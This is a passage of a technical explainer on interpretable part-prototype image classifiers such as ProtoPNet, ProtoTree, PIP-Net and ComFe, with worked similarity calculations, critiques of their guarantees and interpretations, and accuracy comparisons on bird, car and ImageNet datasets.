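Unlike the maritime tree, the classifier uses these words. For each class, it multiplies the patch's similarity to each prototype by the membership degree of the word that best fits that similarity, then averages the products. It assigns the patch to the class with the higher average, and the image to the class assigned to the majority of its patches.

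Under this formula, a patch can lose support for a class by becoming more similar to one of the class's prototypes, which a reader would not guess from the words. Suppose the sets for one prototype peak at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each falls to zero at its neighbour's peak. A similarity of 0.5 is medium to degree 1 and contributes 0.5, while a similarity of 0.64 is medium to degree 0.53 and contributes only 0.34.

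On one dataset, the method's AUC for telling abnormal from normal images was 0.99, the same as that of two standard classifiers using the same features. On another, it was 0.80, against 0.83 for the standard classifiers. These results used a backbone trained on images of the digestive tract. With a backbone trained on everyday photographs, the gap on the second dataset was wider, with the method at 0.77 or 0.78 and the standard classifiers at 0.83 or 0.84.

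The prototype images also need careful interpretation. For the two classification datasets, training treats every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, even patches of healthy tissue, so an "abnormal" prototype may show only healthy tissue. The paper describes the clustering both as K-medoids, which would make each prototype a real patch, and as k-means, which would make it an average. It displays the nearest real patch in either case, but under k-means that patch only approximates the prototype, as in xDNN.

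On the dataset where its AUC was 0.80, the method produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that scoring the rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly. The decisions match because the scoring and the classifier use the same class averages, which include every prototype. A printed rule keeps only the few strongest conditions, so two patches could match the same printed conditions but receive different labels because they differ in their similarity to the other prototypes.

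Increasing the number of prototypes per class from 5 to 15 raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 without lengthening the printed rules. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis present this as an advantage, but it also means that the rules leave out a growing share of the evidence behind each decision. They leave the question of how well clinicians understand the rules to future work.

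## How ProtoPNet classifies an image

The prototype classifiers described so far show a picture beside each prototype, but the picture only approximates the numbers that the classifier compares. Li and colleagues decode the picture from those numbers, and xDNN shows one photograph in place of an average over many. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, removes this mismatch by making every prototype an exact copy of the features at one position in one training photograph. It also compares parts of images rather than whole images.

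Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a fixed split into training and test images. Each photograph is labeled with the species, a box around the bird, its outline and the positions of 15 body parts. ProtoPNet's training uses the species names, and the boxes for cropping, but not the part positions, so the network has no information about which pixels belong to a head or a wing.

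### From a photograph to a score for each species

The network classifies a cropped photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in five steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. Each patch is a list of, say, 128 numbers between 0 and 1.
2. For each prototype, which is also a list of 128 numbers, the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 patches.
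3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This is the prototype activation.
5. For each species, it multiplies every prototype activation by a weight and adds up the results. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

The backbone is a VGG, ResNet or DenseNet image network pretrained on ImageNet, with two small layers added at the end. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, and the network compares every prototype with each of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 feature map, so a single photograph requires 2,000 × 49 = 98,000 distances. Ten prototypes per species seems to be enough, since accuracy with a VGG-16 backbone was 72.4 percent with five, 76.1 percent with ten and 76.2 percent with fifteen.

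The similarity in the third step is

$$s = \log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.21, the highest possible value. A squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and larger distances give values ever closer to zero.

A small change in distance affects the similarity much more near the prototype than far from it. If the squared distance falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the similarity rises by 0.68, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.29 adds less than 0.03. The similarity score is therefore harder to interpret than a membership degree. A membership degree of 0.9 out of 1 is clearly a good fit, but a similarity of 3.93 means little without the formula.

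The fourth step keeps only the highest similarity, so the position of the match doesn't affect the score. A head in the top left corner counts as much as one in the middle, and two matching heads count no more than one. Several prototypes can match the same patch.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, with one prototype each. The patch closest to A's prototype has a squared distance of 0.02, and the patch closest to B's has 0.30. The similarities are

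$$s_A = \log\frac{1.02}{0.0201} = 3.93 \qquad\qquad s_B = \log\frac{1.30}{0.3001} = 1.47$$

These values are close to those in an illustration by Chen and colleagues, where a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow head prototype.

At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Class A therefore scores 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47 = 3.19, and class B scores 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93 = −0.50. The softmax gives A a probability of about 98 percent.

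At these values, the negative weights cannot change which class wins, even though they look like separate evidence against a class. Each class's score is the sum of its own similarities minus half the sum of the other classes' similarities. This equals 1.5 times its own sum minus half the total over all prototypes. That total is the same for every class, so it does not affect their ranking. In the example, A leads by 2.46 on own-class similarities alone and by 1.5 times as much, or 3.69, in the final scores.

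### Shaping the latent space

Training has three stages, and developers can go through them more than once. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. It minimises the classification error plus two further costs:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \in \text{own}(i)} d_{ij}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \notin \text{own}(i)} d_{ij}^2$$

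Here $d_{ij}^2$ is the squared distance from prototype $j$ to the closest patch of training image $i$, and own($i$) is the set of prototypes for that image's species. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every image has a patch close to at least one prototype of its own species. The separation cost, Sep, is low when all of an image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. If the photograph in the worked example belongs to class A, it contributes 0.02 to the average for Clst and −0.30 to the average for Sep.

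The two loss terms act much like the pull and push in LVQ. The main difference is that ProtoPNet also changes the backbone, so training moves the photograph's patches in latent space as well as the prototypes. LVQ moves only the prototypes, because a flower's measurements are fixed. In ProtoPNet, training can bring parts of different birds close together if that reduces the error, whether or not the parts look alike.

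This stage helps readability by giving each species its own prototypes. If a prototype encoded a feature that many species share, such as a plain brown back, it would match photographs of the wrong species, raising both the separation cost and the classification error. The explanations should therefore refer to distinctive parts. But training also discourages ProtoPNet from using the brown back, which a field guide might well mention.

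Developers still use both costs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), for example, adapts them to a different measure of similarity.

### Projection onto real photographs

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not match any patch of a photograph. Prototype projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its own species. The code released by Chen and colleagues also trains on altered copies of the photographs, but it projects only onto the unaltered crops.

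Projection contributes the most to readability. Li and colleagues used a loss term, $R_1$, to keep prototypes near training images, but still needed a decoder to draw them. Projection reduces the distance between a prototype and its nearest training patch to zero, so the photograph that supplied the patch can illustrate the prototype. It also returns to the data any prototype that repeated pushes have moved away.

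Prototypes can drift away from their source images while the backbone trains (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024, *This Looks Better than That*). The network therefore needs a final projection, after which only the last layer may change.

Moving the prototypes changes the similarities and could change the predictions. In the worked example, the distance from A's prototype to its closest patch is 0.141 (the square root of 0.02), and the distance for B's is 0.548. Suppose projection moves each prototype by 0.03. In the worst case for A, its prototype moves directly away from its closest patch and B's moves directly towards its own. The similarities then become 3.55 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model still predicts A by a wide margin.

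### What Theorem 2.1 guarantees

Chen and colleagues generalise this reasoning in their Theorem 2.1. They prove that a photograph the network classifies correctly before projection keeps the same prediction afterwards if the prototypes move only a little and the correct species has a large enough lead over the runner-up.

The theorem makes "a little" precise with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Its assumptions are as follows, with figures for $\delta$ = 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001:

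- The patch closest to each prototype before projection is still the closest one afterwards.
- Each prototype of the correct species moves by at most 22 percent of its distance to its closest patch in the photograph, and that distance is at most 0.71.
- Each prototype of any other species moves by at most 18 percent of that distance, minus 0.01.
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
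- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.

Under these conditions, the score of the correct species falls by at most $\Delta$, and the score of any other species rises by at most $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

A lead of at least $2\Delta$ is therefore safe. With ten prototypes per species and $\delta$ = 0.5, $2\Delta$ is 16.2. No choice of $\delta$ brings it below 13.9, because the product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2.

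That is a demanding requirement. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a finished network gives a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker 32.7 points for the correct species and 16.9 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The lead of 15.9 would be too small to meet the requirement at $\delta$ = 0.5. The bound is also loose. It allows each similarity to fall by 0.81, but if A's prototype moved the full 22 percent away from the photograph's patch, the similarity would fall by only 0.39. Projection may therefore leave unchanged many predictions that the theorem does not cover.

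The assumed weights of 1 and 0 differ from those at the start of the actual training, which are 1 and −0.5. This matters little, since both sets of weights rank the species in the same order, though the actual ones make the leads 1.5 times as large. It is less certain that the prototypes move only a little. Chen and colleagues say that the cluster cost ensures this, but that cost depends only on how close each image is to the nearest of its species' ten prototypes. A prototype that is never the nearest is unaffected by the cost and could end up far from any patch.

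The theorem guarantees that projection won't change the network's accuracy only for photographs that meet its conditions, but some accounts overstate this result. For example, Pitteri (2023) writes in the lecture slides *Latent space prototype interpretability* that projection doesn't change accuracy. Willard and colleagues observe that projection can reduce accuracy early in training, with the effect settling down later. They therefore measure accuracy before and after each projection when deciding whether to stop training.

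The theorem also applies only to predictions. It does not imply that the training patch resembles the matched part of a new photograph, or even that it shows part of a bird. If the nearest latent patch showed a branch, projection could replace the prototype with that patch without changing any prediction.

The 2019 paper's evidence for resemblance is a set of examples. The patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Chen and colleagues write that the nearest patches generally show the same thing, but give no count in the main paper. They add that a prototype whose nearest patches come from a mixture of species usually represents background, and that a pruning step can remove such prototypes automatically.

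### Refitting the last layer

In the final stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed, and training adjusts only the 400,000 weights that connect prototypes to species. Of these, 2,000 connect a prototype to its own species. Training minimizes the classification error plus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the other 398,000 weights, which pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. Because this problem is convex, training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

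When the weights linking a species to other species' prototypes are near zero, the network makes little use of what Chen and colleagues call negative reasoning, which assigns a bird to one species because it does not look like another. In the worked example, A's score would become 3.93 and B's 1.47, each based on a single comparison. A person can then work out the score for a species from its ten prototypes instead of all 2,000. The result is only approximate if the other 1,990 weights are not exactly zero, since their small contributions could add up.

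Chen and colleagues report that this stage also improves accuracy. It can do so because each prototype now gets its own weight, so reliable prototypes can count for more than unreliable ones.

### What the user sees

The explanation of a decision looks like a scoring sheet. For each prototype, the user sees the new photograph with a box around the matched part, the training photograph that supplied the prototype, a heat map, the similarity, the weight and the resulting points. In the woodpecker example, the three highest rows for each species contain these numbers:

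| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The first row matches the bird's head with the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a training photograph, and the second matches its wing with a wing. The weights are all close to 1, so nearly all of the difference between the species' scores comes from the similarities. As in a fuzzy classifier with additive voting, no single row determines the result. The three rows shown for the red-bellied woodpecker contribute 16.9 of its 32.7 points, and the rest come from rows omitted from the printed example.

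The heat map starts as a 7 by 7 grid of similarities between one prototype and the patches of the photograph. The program enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which creates smooth shading between grid positions but adds no information. To show a prototype, the program finds the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels in the enlarged map of its source photograph and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, these pixels cover about two and a half grid squares. The share is always 5 percent, however sharply the map peaks, and if the highest-scoring pixels lie in two separate places, the rectangle includes everything between them.

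Chen and colleagues contrast this display with methods that only highlight parts of the photograph. As Rudin's husky example showed, highlighting alone doesn't reveal what kind of evidence a network found. ProtoPNet also shows the training example it compared each part with. A user who sees a woodpecker's head matched with a picture of a branch can tell that something has gone wrong.

### Arithmetic and interpretation

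*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) puts such an explanation into words for a clay-coloured sparrow: "its head looks like that prototypical head". The network produces no words, so a person has to look at the two boxes, recognise a head in both and write the sentence. Only part of what the sentence conveys follows exactly from the computation, and the rest is the person's inference.

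| Part of the explanation | What is exact | What the reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Training patch | The prototype has the same numbers as one grid position of this photograph | The numbers encode what the crop shows, such as a red crown |
| Similarity | It follows from the distance between two lists of numbers | The two parts look alike to a person |
| Heat map | It shows the similarity at each of 49 grid positions | The bright pixels produced the score |
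| Weight and points | The products add up to the score, apart from small contributions by other species' prototypes | A part with a higher weight is a better field mark |

The exact column tells the reader more than a saliency map of a black box can, because the network computes the species' score from these prototypes, similarities and weights. But it is hardly an explanation by itself, since a list of distances and grid positions would mean nothing to a birdwatcher. The inferences in the last column make the display informative, but neither the training costs nor Theorem 2.1 guarantees any of them.

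Researchers questioned these inferences early on. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, argue that the prototypes need explaining, since a crop doesn't show whether the network relies on its colour, shape or texture. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) disputes the reading of the heat map.

ProtoPNet multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight to get the points the prototype contributes to a class. Some prototypes may have higher similarities than others across all photographs, so a prototype with a small weight can contribute more points than one with a large weight. The points are therefore a better guide than the weights to what mattered in a particular decision.

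### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks that had the same backbones and the same cropped training photographs, but no prototype layer. The figures for birds are averages of three runs:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet (%) | Plain network (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
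| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest plain networks and lowered that of the other four. The most accurate network was the plain ResNet-34, at 82.3 percent, about two points above the best ProtoPNet. That is a small loss if the explanations are worth having, but the result does not quite support Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate.

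Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as on par with some of the best deep models trained on cropped photographs, such as one with 85.1 percent. But combining plain networks usually improves their accuracy too, and Chen and colleagues don't report results for such a combination. The combined ProtoPNet also has 30 prototypes per species, so its list of prototype scores is three times as long.

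Cropping made the task easier, but it requires a person or program to draw a box around the bird first. On whole photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 percent, 4 to 6 points lower than ProtoPNets with the same backbones scored on cropped photographs. Combining the three gave 80.8 percent. Willard and colleagues later listed results on whole photographs for six backbones. ProtoPNet beat the plain network on two of them and trailed it by up to 4.6 points on the other four.

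The second test used Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the matching plain networks in accuracy. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for the best of the other deep models that Chen and colleagues cite. *ProtoSolo* (2025) lists 86.1 percent for a single ProtoPNet.

More recent part-prototype networks are more accurate. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025), for instance, reports 87.8 percent accuracy on birds and 88.9 percent on cars with a single network. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, achieved part of the improvement with a small change to the 2019 design. They replaced the distance between a patch and a prototype with the angle between them.

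## How later part-prototype networks changed the design

ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes to tell 200 bird species apart, and some of these prototypes show branches or sky instead of birds. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) calls this background matching a key weakness. Most later networks try to use fewer prototypes, improve what they show, or both. They keep ProtoPNet's three parts: the backbone, the comparison with prototypes and the layer that computes class scores. Willard and colleagues built ProtoPNeXt, software that lets developers swap each part separately and test what each change contributes.

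### The decision layer

Training discourages ProtoPNet from using features that several species share. ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the last layer with a binary tree that has a prototype at each split. Species on both sides of a later split can share the prototypes that come before it.

The tree is soft, so a photograph goes down both branches at once. If it matches the first prototype to degree 0.9, the "present" branch gets 0.9 of its weight and the "absent" branch gets 0.1. A match of 0.8 at the next node leaves 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the weight at the end of the "present, present" path. Each path ends in a list of species probabilities, and the prediction is the average of these lists, weighted by the share that reaches each one. Each path is therefore a fuzzy rule that uses multiplication for "and".

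Describing a path through a nine-level tree takes only nine comparisons. But even if all nine match to degree 0.9, the path carries just 39 percent of the weight, so quoting it alone can misstate the decision, just as quoting one rule can under additive voting. A path can also run mostly through "absent" branches, in which case the explanation mostly lists parts the bird doesn't have. This is the negative reasoning that ProtoPNet's final training stage is meant to remove.

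Rymarczyk and colleagues kept the weighted sum but let species share prototypes. ProtoPShare (2021) trains an ordinary ProtoPNet and then gradually merges prototypes, so that several species use the ones that remain. ProtoPool (2022) learns the sharing during training. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes how ProtoPool works. Each species has a fixed number of slots, and each slot holds weights over all the prototypes that add up to 1. Training adds random noise to these weights and gradually reduces it, until each slot puts nearly all its weight on one prototype. An extra loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two of a species' slots.

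A shared prototype could easily settle on sky or foliage. ProtoPool therefore replaces ProtoPNet's highest similarity with focal similarity, the maximum minus the mean:

$$g_j = \max_l s_{lj} - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s_{lj}$$

Here $s_{lj}$ is the similarity of prototype $j$ to patch $l$, and $L$ is the number of patches, 49 for a 7 by 7 grid. A prototype that scores 4 at one position and 0.5 at the other 48 gets 4 − 0.57 = 3.43. A prototype that scores 4 everywhere, as one representing blue sky might, gets 0.

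But the score now depends on all 49 patches, so a box around the best match no longer explains it. If a close-up makes a wing pattern fill 24 patches instead of one, with the same similarity values, the score drops from 3.43 to 1.79.

Even with focal similarity, ProtoPool's 205 prototypes for the 200 bird species overlapped the background more than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net in Schlinge and colleagues' tests. The researchers suggest that backgrounds are easy to use as shared prototypes because species often have them in common. ProtoPool also had about one negative weight for every two positive ones, compared with one for every four in ProtoPNet, so a larger share of its scoring sheet is evidence against species.

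PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) allows no negative weights. During training, it also replaces each class total $t$ with $\log(t^2+1)$. Increasing a total from 1 to 2 then raises the result by 0.92, but increasing it from 10 to 11 raises it by only 0.19. The network therefore gains little from large weights, and training drives most weights to zero. According to the paper, the network can abstain when a photograph contains no relevant prototype, because every class total is then close to zero.

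Positive weights are easier to add up, but they can still hide a comparison between classes. Suppose species B looks exactly like species A except for an extra wing stripe. PIP-Net cannot subtract from A's score when it detects a stripe, so it might give their shared head shape a weight of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, and the stripe a weight of 0.5 for B. These weights classify both species correctly. But the head shape has a higher weight for A because A lacks the stripe, even though the head shape is equally good evidence for both species.

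### How similarity is measured

ProtoPNet compares a patch with a prototype by Euclidean distance, which depends on the lengths of the two lists of numbers as well as their directions. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(z,p) = \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}$$

The patch (3, 4) and the prototype (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value. The distance between them is 4 because the patch has length 5 and the prototype has length 1.

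TesNet, from 2021, was an early part-prototype network that used this kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues made the prototypes of each species roughly perpendicular to each other, so that they wouldn't all encode the same feature. Another loss term keeps the sets of prototype directions for different species apart. TesNet was more accurate than ProtoPNet, and these additions seemed a natural explanation.

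Willard and colleagues tested that explanation by tuning three designs on whole photographs of birds, with the same computing budget for each of six backbones. The designs were the original ProtoPNet (which uses Euclidean distance), ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, and a cosine version that also let the pieces of a prototype shift position. For every backbone, the first settings they tried with cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than the best Euclidean network in the whole search. Letting the pieces move made little further difference. They conclude that cosine similarity accounts for a large part of the gains reported for TesNet and similar networks.

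Moffett and colleagues extended the test to five designs. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) gives these results for birds with a DenseNet-161 backbone, taking the network that did best on validation data:

| Design | Euclidean accuracy (%) | Prototypes | Cosine accuracy (%) | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 | 1,983 | 78.6 | 1,062 |
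| TesNet | 74.0 | 2,633 | 77.4 | 1,204 |
| ST-ProtoPNet (two sets of prototypes) | 76.5 | 2,743 | 78.1 | 2,731 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet (movable pieces) | 50.0 | 1,744 | 76.9 | 7,764 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 | 198 | 64.2 | 199 |

With cosine similarity, the first four designs are within two points of each other, and the oldest is the most accurate. ProtoTree has by far the fewest prototypes but is 14 points behind ProtoPNet. The networks were not fully optimised, so the table partly measures how easy each design is to tune. The benefit of cosine similarity also depends on the backbone. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on wildlife photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy rose only from 84.5 to 86.5 percent, and TesNet's fell from 86.3 to 86.2.

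Most of the improvement comes from ignoring length. If both lists are first scaled to length 1, then

$$\|z-p\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(z,p)$$

so distance and cosine rank every patch in the same order. The only remaining difference is ProtoPNet's logarithm, which makes scores rise steeply near a perfect match. Scaling alone raised the Euclidean ProtoPNet from 69.2 to 77.8 percent, close to the 78.6 with cosine. With a VGG-19 backbone, however, scaling lowered accuracy from 69.2 to 67.3 percent, while cosine reached 73.4, so scaling is not the whole explanation.

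The table counts only distinct prototypes, while earlier papers usually reported the initial number. The initial number is only an upper bound because projection can move several prototypes to the same training patch, which makes them identical. Among the best ProtoPNets for birds with this backbone, about 65 percent of the initial prototypes remained distinct with Euclidean distance, and 29 percent with cosine similarity. One of Willard and colleagues' networks has 253 prototypes for 200 species and classifies 86.2 percent of whole photographs correctly.

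Cosine similarity ignores the length of a patch's feature vector. If the backbone gives a blurred wing stripe the same direction as a sharp one but a shorter length, the two match the prototype equally well. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) notes that some networks scale only the prototypes and use the product $z \cdot p$. A patch whose vector is twice as long in the same direction then scores twice as high.

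Gaussian prototypes go back to distance but give each prototype its own spread $\sigma$:

$$s(z) = -\frac{\|z-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log Z$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre, and $Z$ grows with $\sigma$, which keeps a very broad prototype from matching everything. The first term is the logarithm of a Gaussian fuzzy rule's firing strength. It is −2 for a patch 2 units from a prototype with a spread of 1, and −1.125 for a patch 3 units from a prototype with a spread of 2, so the more distant patch can fit better. A prototype for plumage that varies within a species can therefore be broad, while one for a consistent marking can be narrow.

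As with a Gaussian fuzzy rule, a picture of the prototype doesn't show its spread. The spread also didn't improve accuracy in Soria and colleagues' comparison, where the Gaussian network scored 81.4 percent on birds and 72.8 percent on flowers, compared with 83.9 and 82.8 for ProtoPNet. They tested only the simplest form, with the same spread in every direction. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes another, HyperPG, which applies a Gaussian to cosine similarities instead of distances.

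### What counts as a prototype

PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors. Its backbone produces, say, 2,048 numbers at each grid position, and prototype 112 is simply the 112th number. A softmax turns the numbers at each position into shares, and the prototype's score is its highest share anywhere in the image:

$$p_{lj} = \frac{e^{z_{lj}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{lk}}} \qquad\qquad a_j = \max_l\, p_{lj}$$

The softmax encourages each patch to belong to one prototype. With only three prototypes, for example, a patch with the values 4, 1 and 0 would have shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

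PIP-Net tries to make each prototype correspond to a part that a person would recognise, which nothing in the earlier designs ensures. Before using any class labels, it makes two altered versions of each image, for example with different colours, and trains the backbone to assign the same prototype to a patch in both versions. The backbone could satisfy this by assigning every patch in every image to a single prototype, so a second loss term penalises it if any prototype is missing from a batch of training images. PIP-Net then trains the backbone and the last layer together, adding the classification error to the other loss terms.

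Unlike ProtoPNet's loss terms, this teaches the network to ignore differences that people ignore, but it covers only the alterations that the developers thought to include.

PIP-Net also lacks ProtoPNet's exact link between prototype and photograph. It has no stored vector to project onto a training patch, so it displays training patches that score highly for the prototype, none of which defines it. The scores are also harder to interpret, because each depends on the other prototypes' values. If the second value in the example rises from 1 to 4, the first prototype's score falls from 0.94 to 0.50 although its own value hasn't changed.

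ProtoViT (Ma and colleagues, 2024) changes the prototype so that the network can use a vision transformer as its backbone. A vision transformer represents each small square of an image as a list of numbers called a token. A bird's head may cover several squares, so one token can be too small a unit. In ProtoViT, a prototype is a small group of vectors. The network matches each vector with a separate token and adds up the similarities, so the group can adapt to the shape of the part. The user must then interpret several small patches for each prototype instead of one rectangle. A transformer's layers also exchange information between tokens, so a token can contain information from outside its own square. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 85.4 percent for ProtoViT on birds.

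### Accuracy and size on one bird dataset

Published accuracies for these networks were obtained with different backbones, crops and training schedules. Schlinge and colleagues retrained three of the designs on cropped photographs from CUB-200-2011, all with a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. The last column lists accuracies from Soria and colleagues' separate comparison on the same dataset.

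| Network | Accuracy, Schlinge and colleagues (%) | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph | Accuracy, Soria and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 83.9 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 | – |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 82.5 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 82.7 |
| TesNet | – | – | – | 86.8 |
| Gaussian prototypes | – | – | – | 81.4 |

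PIP-Net beats ProtoPNet in one accuracy column but not in the other. Schlinge and colleagues, who call their training conditions suboptimal, trained on only about half of the photographs and gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than the original's 28 by 28. Their figures are therefore better evidence about size than about the accuracy each design can reach.

A prototype counts as "active" here if its score is more than a tenth of the highest in that photograph. The count ignores the weights, so it includes prototypes that have no influence on the predicted species. It also favours PIP-Net, because under its softmax only a few prototypes can have high shares in each patch. That is presumably why PIP-Net's count stays between 68 and 71 across the study's four datasets.

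ProtoPNet and PIP-Net both have about 14 nonzero weights per species, so someone checking the total for one species would have about as many terms to read with either model. PIP-Net's nonzero weights are all positive, while some of ProtoPNet's count against the species. The number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction also depends on the scores of the competing species.

Pruning, which should remove background prototypes, removed only 108 prototypes and hardly changed how much the remaining ones overlapped the background. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that the network had been using the removed prototypes. They may be right, but the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

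Later part-prototype networks are still less accurate than black boxes in some cases. Janusz and colleagues list 84.5 percent accuracy on birds for a plain ResNet-50 and 82.0 percent for PIP-Net with that backbone. With the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, PIP-Net improves to 84.3 percent, but the plain network reaches 88.4 percent, so the gap widens from 2.5 to 4.1 points.

### Beyond birds, cars and medical images

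*PIP-Net* describes ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool as designed only to tell similar things apart, such as bird species or car models. Researchers have since applied part-prototype networks to areas including power-line inspection, deepfake detection and molecular graphs.

Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on two broader image tasks. The first was to classify animals such as bears and cats in the NICO dataset, with the photographs split by colour so that training and test backgrounds would differ. All three networks scored between 89.9 and 91.4 percent. The second task, on another dataset, was to predict 49 visible attributes of animals, several of which apply at once. PIP-Net had an F1 score of 94.5, compared with 92.0 for ProtoPool and 91.7 for ProtoPNet. Both tasks have few classes or attributes, so they don't test whether the designs work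 with thousands of prototypes.

ImageNet has 1,000 kinds of object, so at ten prototypes per class, ProtoPNet would need 10,000 prototypes. It would compute 490,000 distances per photograph, and its last layer would have ten million weights. Mannix and colleagues add that such networks need a lot of memory and have many settings that developers must retune for each dataset.

Their own network, ComFe, keeps the backbone frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. They use a vision transformer already trained on a very large image collection, in whose latent space similar-looking parts tend to be close together. Classification then takes three steps:

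1. A small trained network condenses the hundreds of patches in a photograph into five vectors, which might stand for a bird's head, wings and body, and the background.
2. ComFe compares each vector with three prototypes per class and an equal number of background prototypes, by cosine similarity.
3. It gives each patch class probabilities according to the vectors it resembles, and takes the highest probability of each class over all patches.

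On ImageNet this requires 30,000 comparisons per photograph. Mannix and colleagues report accuracy competitive with comparable black boxes, changing only the batch size and length of training between datasets. The saving comes mainly from the first step, which is also the hardest to interpret because the small network is a transformer, and a person cannot follow how it forms the five vectors. The explanation "this part looks like that prototype" therefore describes a learned summary of the patches.

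Mannix and colleagues say that ComFe is the first interpretable approach they know of at ImageNet scale. The fuzzy classifier DCNFIS had already run on ImageNet in 2023, but it compares whole images.

ProtoQuant, from February 2026, also uses a frozen backbone but has no condensing step. It first clusters latent patches into a codebook of about ten vectors per class, without using class labels. A softmax over cosine similarities then scores each patch against the codebook, much as in PIP-Net, and the last layer has only non-negative weights. Janusz and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy competitive with other part-prototype networks. They say two of these, InfoDisent and EPIC, also work at that scale, but they consider only ProtoQuant's prototypes to be grounded in the training data.

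ProtoQuant grounds its prototypes more weakly than ProtoPNet does. It trains each codebook vector to minimise its squared distance from the patches assigned to it, which makes the vector their average, so a photograph can only approximate it, as in xDNN. The ImageNet results show that readable last layers can handle 1,000 classes when a strong backbone supplies the features, but they do not yet cover prototypes that are exact copies of training patches.

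## Whether the highlighted region produced the score

ProtoPNet computes a similarity score from a latent patch and draws the box shown in the explanation in a separate step. When the box surrounds a bird's head, the pixels inside it didn't necessarily produce the score, though a reader will assume they did.

That step stretches the grid of similarities over the photograph and draws a box around the brightest part. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each grid position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. This assumes that each position describes the matching part of the photograph. ProtoTree first sets every similarity except the highest to zero, so its bright area is a single spot.

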